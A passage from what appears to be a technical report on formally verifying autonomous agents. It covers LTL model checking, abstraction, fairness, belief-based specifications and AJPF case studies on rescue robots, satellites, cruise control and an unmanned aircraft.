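In general, LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. The product can be exponentially large, but Kupferman points out that an algorithm can guess a path to an accepting state and back to it one step at a time, storing only the starting state, the chosen accepting state, the current state, and the number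 of steps taken. This doesn't save time, and practical tools usually store far more.

Kupferman says that the exponential factor rarely appears in practice. Specifications tend to be short while systems are huge, so the difficulty of checking comes from the linear dependence on the system's size.

Systems are huge because every added variable multiplies the number of states, a problem called state explosion. In the Turing lecture, Clarke notes that n independently running processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states, and that an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states. A more realistic rescue robot could record which squares it has searched. On a 10-by-10 grid, this record alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Listing them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. Adding a second robot that can be on any of the 100 squares multiplies the total by 100.

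### Checking large systems

According to Emerson's part of the lecture, listing states one by one may be adequate for systems with about a million states. Larger systems need a method that doesn't visit every state separately.

Symbolic model checking handles whole sets of states at once by describing each set with a logical formula. In a system with 100 Boolean variables, the formula "x₁ is true" describes 2⁹⁹ states. In 1987 Ken McMillan realised that such formulas could be stored compactly as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that test the variables in a fixed order and share repeated parts. To find all the reachable states, the tool starts with the initial states and keeps adding possible next states until the set stops growing. The method can both prove and refute compliance because it still covers the whole model. Clarke reports that it could verify some examples with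 more than 10²⁰ states, and that later refinements reached more than 10¹²⁰. However, some systems have no compact diagrams. For a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, the diagram for the middle output bit is exponentially large in n, whatever the variable order.

Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length k. To check □P, where P is a fact about single states, the tool builds this formula:

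I(v₀) ∧ R(v₀, v₁) ∧ … ∧ R(vₖ₋₁, vₖ) ∧ (¬P(v₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(vₖ))

Here v₀ to vₖ encode k + 1 states. The formula requires that the first state is initial, that each later state can follow the one before it, and that P fails in at least one state. A SAT solver then searches for values that make this Boolean formula true, and any solution is a counterexample. For liveness properties, the formula also requires a step from the last state to itself or to an earlier state, so that the path ends in a loop. For the faulty robot, k = 2 is enough: s0, s1, s0, with the last state looping to itself. Clarke cites a circuit with 9,510 memory cells and 9,499 inputs in which this method found the shortest counterexample, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds.

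If the solver finds no solution, a longer counterexample may still exist, so bounded checking is mainly a way to refute compliance. It can also prove a safety property that rules out a set of bad states, provided that the bound k is at least the diameter of the system, the greatest number of steps in a shortest path between any two states. The repaired robot has a diameter of 2, so if it could reach a bad state, it could do so within two steps. The diameter of a large circuit is usually hard to compute. Bounded checking can also be combined with induction, which proves a safety property P by showing that P holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

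Abstraction replaces the system with a smaller model that leaves out some detail. How the smaller model relates to the original determines whether abstraction can prove compliance, disprove it, or both.

| Method | If it finds a counterexample | If it finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | the model violates the property | the model satisfies the property |
| Bounded | the model violates the property | the model has no counterexample of length up to k |
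| Over-approximate abstraction | the system may or may not violate the property | the system satisfies the property |

### False alarms from abstraction

An over-approximate model can produce every trace of the real system and possibly others. Such models are useful for checking LTL specifications because a system complies when all its traces satisfy the formula. If every trace of the model satisfies it, so does every trace of the real system, which means the check can't miss a real violation. But the model may violate the formula only on traces that the real system can't produce, in which case the alarm is false.

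A common way to build such a model is to merge states. Clarke gives three conditions for a correct merger: the system's initial state corresponds to the model's, every step in the system has a matching step in the model, and merged states agree on all the facts that the model keeps. Clarke, Grumberg and Long proved that, under these conditions, any property about all paths that holds in the model also holds in the system.

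Clarke illustrates a false alarm with a system that has one state where STOP is true and two where it is false. The real system satisfies □◇STOP. The abstraction merges the two states where STOP is false, which turns the step between them into a loop that the abstract model can repeat forever without reaching STOP.

Something similar could happen with the rescue robot. Suppose it reboots only when its battery is low, and always recharges before that happens. A model that omits the battery merges "found, battery full" with "found, battery low". The merged state must have a transition back to searching, because the robot would reboot if its battery were low. The model checker then returns the counterexample s0, s1, then s0 forever, although the real robot can never reboot in s1.

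Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates the response to such alarms. The tool tries to replay the counterexample on the original system. If the replay succeeds, the violation is real. If it fails, the tool uses the failure to add detail to the model, in this case the battery level, and checks again until it has a proof or a real counterexample. For a finite system, the loop must end, since in the worst case the refinements restore every detail. Software model checkers such as Microsoft's SLAM use this method.

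The guarantee covers LTL properties but not claims that something remains possible. An over-approximate model may contain a step to "off" that the real agent lacks, and so satisfy AG EF off when the agent does not. The guarantee also depends on the model including everything the real system can do. The earlier five-step model failed this condition because it omitted the reboot.

### Fairness

The robot in the first table of this report could delay sending its message by taking the step s1→s1, and it had no step from s1 to s0. Checking it gives the counterexample s0, then s1 forever. A designer might object that this is unrealistic because s1→s1 might represent waiting for a busy radio channel that always clears eventually, although nobody can put a limit on the delay.

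A fairness assumption excludes traces in which a possible step is neglected forever. Weak fairness requires that a step that stays possible from some point on is taken infinitely often. Strong fairness requires the same of any step that is possible infinitely often, even if it is sometimes unavailable in between. In this model, the robot can send a report only in s1, so the two assumptions for reporting are:

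- weak fairness: ◇□found → □◇reported
- strong fairness: □◇found → □◇reported

Both are LTL formulas, so the verifier can check "fairness → specification" instead of the specification alone. It then searches for a fair trace that violates the specification. With weak fairness, the robot that puts off reports now passes without any change to its behavior, because it can avoid reporting a find only by staying in s1 forever, and that trace isn't fair.

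Neither fairness assumption rules out the counterexample for the robot that forgets. The robot visits s1 only once, so it doesn't neglect a step that keeps being available, and the trace is fair in both senses. The robot would pass if we assumed strong fairness and also that it finds survivors infinitely often, □◇found. It would then report infinitely often, so a report would follow every find, though it might be about a different survivor. Assuming □◇found also requires that the disaster site never run out of survivors to find.

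Whether a fairness assumption is reasonable depends on whose behaviour it describes. If the radio channel causes the delay, the assumption is about the environment, and engineers can look for evidence that the channel clears. If the robot itself chooses when to report, assuming fairness means assuming most of what the check was meant to establish. Probabilities can sometimes justify the assumption. If the robot reports with a fixed positive probability at each step, endless delay in s1 has probability zero.

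### Deductive proof

Searching every state requires a finite number of states. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012), in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, describe model checking as a technique for systems that are finite or have finite abstractions. Deductive proof does not require a finite number of states. Fisher and Dennis describe it as writing the system's behaviour as a logical formula S and the requirement as a formula R, then proving that S implies R.

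Suppose the rescue robot keeps a queue of unreported finds with no limit on its length, so the robot has infinitely many states. At every step, it reports the find at the front of the queue, and any new finds join at the back. We can prove that it eventually reports every find. Take any find in the queue, and let r be the number of finds ahead of it. New finds join behind it, so each step reduces r by one until it reaches zero. The robot therefore reports the find within r + 1 steps. This proof covers a queue of any length, whereas a model checker that lists states would need a limit, say ten finds, and its result would apply only up to that limit.

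The hard part is finding the right quantity, which here is the number of reports ahead in the queue. Software can automate many of the steps, but no algorithm can settle every such question about programs with infinitely many states. In the lecture, Emerson says that the manual proofs of the 1970s could take several pages for a very short program, and that the method did not scale to industrial programs.

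An engineer also learns less from a failed proof than from a failed model check. If the robot sends the newest report first, the argument above no longer works, because new finds can join ahead of an old one. This doesn't show that the robot breaks its requirement, since another argument might succeed. To show that it does, someone has to find the trace in which a new find arrives at every step and the robot never gets to the oldest one. Emerson thinks engineers have been slower to adopt deductive methods partly because these methods give limited help with finding bugs.

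## Judging a decision by what the agent believes

A rescue robot that reports a survivor over a broken radio has made the right choice, although nobody receives the report. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster propose verifying such choices instead of their results. The verifier shows that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes will lead to a bad situation. Other methods deal with what happens in the world. Researchers still use the approach. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) gives the example of proving that a robot will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location".

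Judging a decision by the agent's beliefs separates accidents from deliberate harm. If a robot causes danger, a verifier can check whether its beliefs were inaccurate or whether it believed the action was dangerous and took it anyway. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call the agent "innocent" in the first case.

### Operators for beliefs, goals and intentions

An LTL formula can refer only to the facts in a state's label. Dennis and colleagues therefore use a language with five more operators, most of which refer to the contents of a BDI agent's data store.

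| Operator | In words | True when |
|---|---|---|
| B f | the agent believes f | f follows from the agent's stored beliefs and its rules for drawing conclusions |
| G f | the agent has the goal f | f is among the agent's goals |
| I f | the agent intends f | f is among its goals, and it has selected a plan for achieving f |
| A f | the agent does f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent took it |
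| P(f) | f is there to perceive | f is a percept that holds in the environment, for example in a simulation |

These definitions make no claim about whether software has a mental life. A robot that has the goal of freeing a survivor but has no applicable plan satisfies G free but not I free, and a program can check this by inspecting the robot's goals and plans.

Dennis and colleagues illustrate the operators with this formula:

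B found_human → ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)

In words, if the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then now or later it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. A working specification would put □ in front, so that the rule also applies if the robot forms this belief after the start.

The formula places few conditions on what happens in the world. A robot complies if it forms the intention and then fails to move the rubble, or if it wrongly believes that the survivor has already got out. It also complies if it drops the intention one step after forming it, because the formula has no rule about keeping intentions.

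### The argument for verifying decisions

The case for this approach has three premises:

1. Nobody can model the world precisely enough to prove what an action will bring about.
2. The agent's choices are finite, and a verifier can inspect them.
3. People judge a human operator on the information the operator had.

The conclusion is that a proof should be about the agent's decisions.

A proof about the world can use an inexact model if the model includes everything the world might do, or if the proof states an assumption about what the world won't do. Nobody has an exact model of a collapsed building, for example, but this rules out only unconditional guarantees about it, not conditional ones. Dennis and colleagues also give a different reason for starting from the agent's decisions, which seems stronger. A detailed model of the world has many assumptions buried in its code, where users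 and even modellers may overlook them. Starting from the agent's decisions and adding assumptions as separate formulas keeps them visible.

Judging a decision by what the agent believes still requires somebody to model the world, by working out the consequences of actions and putting them into the agent. An agent can avoid options that it believes are dangerous only if it has beliefs about where its options lead. Without such beliefs, it trivially meets the requirement never to choose an option that it believes is unsafe, even if its choices are dangerous.

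The second premise holds for many BDI programs. Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control agent receives four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is accelerating, and whether the driver is braking. The verifier can check the agent's response to all 16 combinations. In four of them the driver is braking and accelerating at once, which a broken sensor could report. State explosion is still a risk, since each further yes-or-no input doubles the number of combinations. The premise also depends on the agent storing its beliefs in a form that people can read.

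The comparison with human operators supports a stricter standard than the one in the proposal, because we judge people on what they could have found out as well as on what they believed. Fisher, Dennis and Webster say that we consider a person's behaviour safe if they took into account all the information they had access to and competently made the safest decision they considered possible. A driver who changes lanes without looking in the mirror may have no belief about the car alongside, so they didn't choose anything they believed was unsafe. Most people would still blame the driver, who could have seen the car by looking.

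The premises therefore give good reasons to verify decisions, but not decisions alone. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this, since they leave the accuracy of the agent's beliefs to a separate analysis. How much that analysis must cover depends on how the requirement on decisions is written.

### Believing that nothing is wrong

To judge an agent by its beliefs rather than by outcomes, Dennis and colleagues change the formulas. The safety property □¬bad becomes □B¬bad, and the liveness property ◇good becomes ◇B good. They explain □B¬bad as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that describes a different formula, □¬B bad.

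The two differ when the agent has no opinion. Suppose "bad" means that the robot is under an unstable ceiling:

| What the robot believes | B¬bad | ¬B bad |
|---|---|---|
| the ceiling is stable | true | true |
| nothing either way | false | true |
| the ceiling is unstable | false | false |

A robot that cannot assess ceilings stays in the middle row. It violates □B¬bad from the start but satisfies □¬B bad on every trace, even if it spends the whole mission under a ceiling that is about to fall. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, □B¬bad implies □¬B bad, but the reverse doesn't hold, because an agent with no beliefs satisfies □¬B bad for any choice of "bad".

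*A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (Rakow, 2022) defines two operators for an agent that considers several versions of the world possible. Kφ means that φ holds in all of them, and Bφ means that φ holds in at least one. An agent with no opinion about the ceiling considers both a stable and an unstable one possible, so K¬bad is false and B bad is true. Rakow's B is therefore weaker than the B of Dennis and colleagues, which is closer to her K.

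In Dennis and colleagues' language, B applies only to single atomic statements. An author can write ¬B bad but not B¬bad, so the stronger requirement needs a positive statement such as "safe". Their cruise-control property has this form:

□(A accelerate → B safe)

A car with no opinion about whether it is safe must not accelerate. Under □(A accelerate → ¬B unsafe), it could.

The cruise-control formula also ties the belief to an action, which □¬B bad does not. Suppose a wall collapses near a robot that did nothing to cause it. If the robot notices, it believes something bad has happened and violates □¬B bad, whereas a robot that failed to notice would comply. Since the proposal concerns choices, its formulas should mention actions or intentions.

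Fisher, Dennis and Webster do offer a formula about intentions. The preprint of *Verifying Autonomous Systems* gives it as:

B(φ → ◇bad) → □¬Iφ

They read this as saying that if the agent believes achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it will never intend φ. The formula forbids too much if the arrow has its usual logical meaning, on which "if φ then ψ" is true whenever φ is false. Let φ be "the door is open". A robot that believes the door is closed would also believe, if it draws all the logical consequences of its beliefs, that if the door is open then something bad will happen. The formula would then forbid it ever to intend to open the door. The ban is also permanent, so it would remain even if the robot had a real reason to fear opening the door and an engineer later removed the danger. We can avoid both problems with this formula:

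□(B□(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ)

This version forbids the intention only while the robot believes that φ would lead to something bad whenever φ held. Neither version can be written in Dennis and colleagues' language, because both apply B to a compound formula. A programmer would have to define an atomic belief such as "opening the door is unsafe" and use it in the requirement.

### False beliefs

Sensor faults can contribute to accidents. The project page for *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* cites the crash of Air France flight 447, in which the only mechanical problem was a temporary malfunction of the speed sensors.

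The searching robot of Dennis and colleagues shows what a faulty sensor does to a proof about beliefs. They verified that the robot believes it can leave only if it believes it has found the human or believes that the area is empty:

□(B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The robot's code records a square as empty when the robot is in it and doesn't believe a human is there. Suppose the robot's human detector is dead. On a three-by-three grid, the robot visits all nine squares, records each one as empty, concludes that the area is empty and believes that it can leave. It satisfies the formula even if it has missed a survivor, because the code treats the lack of a belief that someone is there as grounds for believing the square is empty. Recording a square as empty only after a positive "sensor working, nobody detected" reading would prevent this failure, but not one in which the sensor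 appears to be working and is wrong.

Rakow gives an example in which acting on beliefs is worse than acting against them. The agent is a car trying to turn left while another car approaches. If the other car is fast, it will pass in time, but if it is slow, turning causes a collision. The agent cannot observe the type of car directly, but it correctly believes that red cars are fast and blue cars are slow. However, its colour sensor always swaps red and blue, so if it follows its beliefs, it turns in front of slow cars and crashes. If it did the opposite of what its beliefs recommend, it would turn only when the other car is fast and would never crash.

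An agent can obey a requirement never to turn when it believes turning is unsafe and still crash because its sensor is faulty. Another agent with the same faulty sensor can violate the requirement and avoid crashing, because an error in its decision rule cancels out the sensor's error. Meeting a specification about beliefs is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and a proof that the agent meets it gives other drivers little assurance until someone has checked the sensor. This doesn't refute the proposal, since nobody would want to rely on the second agent, which would start crashing if someone repaired its sensor.

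### Beliefs the agent never forms

An agent may also have the right readings but fail to draw a conclusion from them. Suppose the rescue robot's camera detects a crack in the ceiling, but no rule in its program leads from "cracked" to "unstable". The robot will never believe that the ceiling is unstable, so it can never violate □(A enter → ¬B unstable), and a verifier who checks only that property will pass it. This could happen without any intent to deceive the verifier, if a programmer forgot the rule.

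This gap calls for a requirement on how the agent forms beliefs. The percept operator makes it possible to write one:

□(P(cracked) → ◇B unstable)

The program with the missing rule violates this formula. However, the formula still allows the robot to enter the room before drawing the conclusion, so the specification should also include □(A enter → B stable), which requires a positive belief before the robot goes in. A program could easily satisfy that requirement by adding "stable" without evidence, so a verifier also has to check which readings can produce this belief.

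A different failure occurs when the agent could have looked but did not. Suppose the robot has a scanner that can detect cracks, but it enters without using it. There is no reading for it to ignore, so the rule about cracks doesn't apply. An information-gathering requirement covers this case:

¬A enter W A scan

The robot must not enter before it has scanned. One scan would satisfy this rule for every later entry, so a specification for a building with several rooms needs a separate condition for each room and perhaps for each visit.

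Requiring an agent to find out everything it can would be impractical. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Rakow, 2023) counts a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if removing any part of it would make the agent less successful. A car approaching a crossing needs to know whether pedestrians want to cross, but not what colour their shirts are. The size of the group matters if saving time is also a goal, because a large group may make a detour worthwhile.

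Sometimes the agent has to act before it can find out what it needs to know. Rakow's example is a car that doesn't know whether the road ahead is slippery. It cannot stop instantly, and trying to may be dangerous. If the specification required the car to believe that its chosen action is safe, there might be no action it could take, so the agent needs to compare its options instead. Fisher, Dennis and Webster suggest, as future work, verifying that the agent never picks an option it thinks is more likely to end badly than another. This requires degrees of belief, which the operator B doesn't provide. In *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022), Liu and Lakemeyer study programs in which any action or sensor reading may be noisy and every test refers to the agent's subjective beliefs. Their language can express temporal properties similar to those of the probabilistic logic PCTL.

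Rakow's 2022 paper also proposes a general standard for belief formation. The agent must always choose an action that looks best according to its current beliefs, and it must do at least as well in the world as any strategy that acts directly on its observations. Both drivers with the swapped colour sensor fail. One follows its beliefs and crashes, although a strategy that turned whenever the sensor showed blue would not. The other avoids crashing by ignoring its beliefs. To meet the standard, the designer has to change how readings become beliefs. An agent that ignores its readings can also fail, as can one that doesn't look, provided that looking is one of the actions in the model. However, comparing the strategies requires someone to model the world, which the belief-based approach was meant to avoid.

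### Linking beliefs to facts

Dennis and colleagues' approach to the gap between belief and fact is to state the missing link as an assumption. They first verify that if the searching robot never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This result concerns only the robot's beliefs. They then add three assumptions about the world:

- The robot believes it sees a human exactly when they are in the same square.
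- The robot believes it is in a square exactly when it is there.
- There is a human on the grid who doesn't move.

It follows that the robot eventually finds the human. Suppose it never believed it saw one. It would then eventually believe it was in each square, including the human's. Since its beliefs about its position are correct and the human doesn't move, the two would then be in the same square. The robot's sensors are assumed to be correct, so it would believe it saw a human, which contradicts the supposition. The robot therefore eventually believes it sees a human, and by the same assumption it is right. If the human may move, the proof fails, because the two might keep missing each other.

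The same division of work applies when the agent needs to notice that something has gone wrong. Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider a satellite that is meant to stay on a given path. Nobody can prove that it always will, but two weaker claims can together be useful:

- □(¬on_path → ◇B¬on_path): if the satellite leaves the path, it eventually recognises this.
- □(B¬on_path → ◇I on_path): once it recognises this, it eventually intends to return.

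The claim that an agent will come to believe its satellite has left its path when it has depends on the sensors and needs its own evidence. Model checking can establish the second claim, that an agent with this belief will eventually intend to return the satellite to its path. Together, the claims imply that if the satellite leaves its path, the agent will eventually intend to return it, but not that it will succeed.

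Assumptions about sensors don't have to be as strong as perfect accuracy. Martins, Platzer and Leite, in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, argue that because systems such as aircraft act on noisy or mistaken beliefs, realistic models have to include those beliefs if safety guarantees are to hold in practice. Project slides by Platzer and Martins, in *Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an altitude controller as an example. They assume that the perceived altitude exceeds the real altitude by less than some margin ε. The aircraft climbs or descends at one unit of height per unit of time, and the controller decides again before a time T has passed. It may descend only if it believes that

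perceived altitude − T − ε > 0

The aircraft climbs if it considers it possible that this is false, so it never descends when it is unsure.

The controller chooses to descend only when the perceived altitude is greater than T + ε. As long as the altimeter never reads too high by ε or more, the real altitude is then greater than T, and since the aircraft loses less than T before the next decision, it stays above the ground. This conclusion is about the real altitude, even though the controller acts only on its beliefs. Engineers can test the assumption about the altimeter by measuring its error. If the assumption fails, the guarantee about altitude no longer applies. A proof that the controller descends only when it believes it has enough height would still hold, so an investigator would have reason to check the altimeter.

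## Checking the program that makes the decisions

A hand-written model may misrepresent the agent's program, in which case a proof about the model may not hold for the program. Program model checking avoids this risk by executing the program itself and following every path it can take. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker for BDI agents.

### How AJPF runs an agent

Most of the agents below are in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language whose plans have the form "trigger : guard ← body". This plan, slightly shortened, comes from the cruise-control agent of Dennis and colleagues:

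+!at_speed_limit : {B can_accelerate} ← perf(accelerate), wait

The symbol "+!" marks a new goal, so the plan applies when the agent takes on the goal of driving at the speed limit. If the agent believes that it can accelerate, it accelerates, then waits a while before checking whether it has reached the limit. If it doesn't believe that it can accelerate, another plan makes it wait until it does.

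An interpreter written in Java carries out these plans. In AJPF, the interpreter runs on Java PathFinder (JPF), a virtual machine from NASA's Ames Research Center. When more than one thing could happen next, JPF saves the program's state, follows one possibility, and later returns to follow the others.

Much of this branching comes from the agent's inputs. The verifier replaces the real sensors with a small Java environment that picks percepts at random, and JPF branches at each random choice to explore every outcome. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues let percepts change only when the agent acts, assuming for simplicity that reasoning takes no time. Their checks therefore leave out cases in which a percept changes while the agent is deliberating.

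*Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, describes how AJPF uses the property in its search. AJPF first lists the propositions in the formula, such as "agent 1 believes it has reached its destination". After each step of the interpreter, it checks the agent's data store to see which are true. A second program, running on an ordinary Java virtual machine, records a numbered state with these truth values and the transitions between states. These states and transitions form a small transition system, which AJPF combines with the property automaton as described earlier for the rescue robot.

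The builder of an interpreter decides what counts as one step, which may be a single rule of the programming language or a whole cycle of sensing, reasoning and acting. The ○ operator ("at the next moment") would therefore mean different things in different interpreters, which is one reason AJPF's property language doesn't include it.

The program that is checked sometimes differs slightly from the one developers would normally run. AJPF requires an interpreter built with its own toolkit, but programmers in some languages, such as GOAL, normally use a different one. The two interpreters should behave identically, but the proof covers only the one AJPF used. A developer who needs the guarantee can deploy that interpreter, though it may be slower and less convenient.

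### The price in speed

Checking real code with AJPF typically takes minutes or hours, and in extreme cases days, while a conventional model checker can often check a hand-made model in seconds.

To find out which part of verification takes the most time, Dennis, Fisher and Webster checked an agent that coordinates four satellites against six increasingly long formulas. They compared AJPF alone with a combination in which AJPF only generated the transition system and Spin, a widely used model checker, did the rest. For the shortest formula, □¬B bad, AJPF alone took 5 minutes 25 seconds. In the combination, generating the transition system took 5 minutes 17 seconds and Spin added 2 seconds. Executing the Java program therefore takes almost all the time. On the longest formula, AJPF crashed while building the automaton, whereas Spin needed 22 seconds.

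Combining AJPF with Spin saves more time when there are several properties to check, because AJPF can generate the transition system once and Spin can reuse it. By these figures, checking all six formulas would take about ten minutes, while AJPF alone spent almost 37 minutes on the first five. But a regulator may want evidence that both tools are reliable, which is expensive to produce.

Exporting the transition system also lets a probabilistic model checker calculate probabilities, which LTL cannot express. In the same study, an aircraft agent was placed in an environment where its radar detected a possible collision 90% of the time, and the result was exported to one such checker, Prism. Prism calculated a 90% probability that the aircraft would take evasive action whenever a collision was possible. In a larger version, with take-off, air traffic control and navigation instructions, the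 figure fell to 30%. The formula counted only evasive action, and the aircraft sometimes landed or changed its heading instead, so the lower figure doesn't mean that it would crash in the other 70% of cases.

### From one agent to the whole system

Dennis and colleagues' method begins with the agent's program and a list of every input it can receive from outside. The verifier then checks the agent in an environment that may supply any combination of these inputs. Because this environment over-approximates the real one, the check cannot miss a violation that the listed inputs could cause. If the resulting property is too weak to be useful, the verifier adds assumptions about the environment as separate formulas and deduces a stronger property. With several agents, the verifier checks each one separately and combines the results by deduction. When the agent's code changes, the verifier has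 to repeat the model checking, but better information about the environment may require changing only the assumptions.

The list of inputs is easiest to compile when one component translates measurements into beliefs. In the satellites, this component is the abstraction engine, and the verifiers could find every belief it can pass to the agent by reading its code. They found the possible messages in the code of the other agents, so their results don't cover corrupted messages or false ones from an unknown agent.

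The two rescue robots, the searcher s and the lifter l, show how the deduction works. With a subscript to show whose belief each is, AJPF can check these properties of the two robots separately, in slightly simplified form:

- □(Bₛ found → ◇Bₛ sent): if the searcher believes it has found the human, it eventually believes it has sent the lifter a message.
- □(Bₗ received → ◇Bₗ free): if the lifter believes it has received such a message, it eventually believes the human is free.

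Neither property says that messages arrive, so the verifier adds an assumption about the radio:

□(Bₛ sent → ◇Bₗ received)

Suppose the searcher believes at position i that it has found the human. By its own property, it believes at some position j ≥ i that it has sent a message. By the assumption, the lifter believes at some k ≥ j that it has received one, and by the lifter's property it believes at some m ≥ k that the human is free. Since i was arbitrary, we get:

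□(Bₛ found → ◇Bₗ free)

Checking the robots separately keeps each search small, because the tool doesn't have to explore every combination of the two robots' states. The result depends on how the lifter is programmed. Dennis and colleagues also consider a lifter that keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. Nobody can prove that this lifter will eventually believe the human is free, because its sensors might never report this. AJPF can prove only that the lifter eventually either intends to free the human or believes the human is free. To prove the stronger conclusion, the verifier must also assume that whenever the lifter intends to free the human, it eventually believes the rubble is clear.

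This style of argument, called assume-guarantee reasoning, fails if the assumptions are circular. Suppose the searcher sends a location only after the lifter has signaled that it is ready, and the lifter signals this only after receiving a location. Each robot guarantees that it will do its part if the other does. On the trace where both wait forever, both guarantees are true, but nobody gets rescued. The deduction above avoids this problem because it runs in one direction, from the find to the rescue.

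### Satellites that had already passed their tests

The rescue robot examples are small programs written to illustrate the method. The satellite code is a better test, because Dennis and colleagues' project had developed it for other purposes and had already tested it in simulation and on physical hardware. During simulation, a "gremlin" program inserted hardware failures.

Model checking still found gaps in how the agent's plans handled quickly changing information. For example, a thruster could break after the satellite had already aborted its manoeuvre, or be reported broken again just after the agent had repaired it. The programmers added plans for these cases.

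The table gives some of the results for the final code. "Planning succeeds" means that a satellite that asks for a route eventually believes it has one, and "execution succeeds" means that a satellite that follows the route eventually believes it has arrived.

| Situation | What AJPF proved | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| one satellite, no failures | if planning and execution succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | 33 | 10 s |
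| one satellite, any of three thrusters may break | if planning succeeds, it eventually believes it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 19 min |
| one satellite, only thruster x may break | if planning, execution and repairs succeed, it eventually believes it is holding its position | 2,890 | 7 min |
| leader of four satellites | if all satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they are in a line | 1,381 | 18 min |
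| leader, changing formation | if all satellites respond, a believed square is always followed by a believed line | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min |

The number of states doesn't predict the time well, since producing a single state can involve running a lot of Java code, but it does grow quickly as more inputs are allowed to vary. The 33-state check allowed one target position, one route and no broken thrusters. For the third row, the verifiers wanted to include failures of the other two thrusters, but the extra conditions made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time. The method is meant to cover whatever information the agent receives, but in practice it covers every combination of only a few selected inputs. Dennis and colleagues list these inputs next to each result, so a reader can see what the check left out.

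The third row also has an assumption that does more work than it seems to. It includes the condition that a broken thruster never leads the satellite to abort:

□(B broken → □¬B aborted)

The agent itself decides when to abort. A badly written agent that aborted whenever thruster x broke would violate this condition on every trace with a breakage, so the property as a whole would hold for it. The check therefore doesn't show that the agent aborts only when it has to, which would need a separate formula.

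One of the leader's properties has a different weakness, which is that its formula doesn't match its description. As described, the property is that the leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions at once. In the preprint's formula, if the leader believes the satellite is on the left, it doesn't believe that the satellite is both in the middle and on the right. The leader could therefore believe that the satellite is on the left and in the middle. Replacing "and" with "or" would give the intended meaning.

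### Cruise control

The cruise-control case connects a proof about an agent to a proof about the cars' physical motion. Loos and colleagues had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems with continuous motion, to show that cars avoid collisions if they follow certain rules. The rules depend on a safe distance, calculated from the cars' positions and speeds, their braking and acceleration limits, and a maximum reaction time. The model specifies when a car may accelerate or brake but includes little about why it does so.

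Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent with reasons of its own. It tries to reach the speed limit, gives way to the driver's actions, and in a second version follows the British rule of keeping left except to overtake. They then checked that these additions didn't make it break the safety rules. In the single-lane version, the agent accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. In the other version, they proved:

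□(A change_right → B safe_right) ∧ □(A change_left → B safe_left)

The two proofs can be combined only if "safe" is calculated correctly. If a programmer left out the distance a car covers during its reaction time, the agent would still pass verification but could hit the car in front.

The match is also incomplete in the single-lane case. The rules of Loos and colleagues require a moving car to brake when it is too close to the vehicle ahead, whereas the formula about acceleration only forbids it to speed up. A car that kept a constant speed while closing on a lorry would satisfy the formula. The agent has a plan to brake when it is no longer safe, but to complete the argument someone would also have to verify that plan and the time it takes. An LTL formula with ◇ would not be enough, because ◇ sets no time limit and the physical proof relies on a maximum reaction time.

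### An unmanned aircraft and the Rules of the Air

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues set out to give regulators evidence about an agent that makes some of the decisions a pilot would otherwise make. Their Gwendolen agent, the Executive, takes a simulated aircraft from the ramp at one airport to the ramp at another. It repeatedly requests information from seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and the sensor that detects other aircraft.

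They wrote 23 properties. Some come from the British Rules of the Air and others from airmanship, meaning what a competent pilot does without a written rule, which they established by interviewing experts. These are typical:

| Requirement | Formula, simplified |
|---|---|
| do not taxi without permission | □(B taxiing → B taxi_clearance) |
| avoid other aircraft | □(B intruder → ◇B emergency_avoid) |
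| pay attention to air traffic control | □◇B polled_atc |
| check the fuel before taxiing | □(A start_taxi → B fuel_level) |

The formula for avoiding aircraft stands for three separate rules, one of which requires two aircraft that meet head-on to turn right, but it doesn't mention a direction. The route planner is supposed to calculate the right turn when the Executive enters its emergency phase, so the proof covers the agent's decision to avoid the other aircraft but not the planner's calculation. The formula also sets no deadline, although a pilot has only seconds to act.

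Model checking found a fault that flight simulation had missed. The Executive was supposed to delete each belief about its fuel level eventually, so that an old reading could not survive next to a new one:

□(B fuel(level, L, N) → ◇¬B fuel(level, L, N))

Here L is the amount of fuel and N is the number of the reading. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes 41 seconds and 28 states. The agent received fuel readings at three points in its mission but deleted them at only two. With two readings in its data store, it might have used the wrong one and approved a route for which it had too little fuel. The simulated flights hadn't revealed this because the aircraft always carried enough. After the programmers added the missing deletion, AJPF needed almost two hours and 365 states to prove the property.

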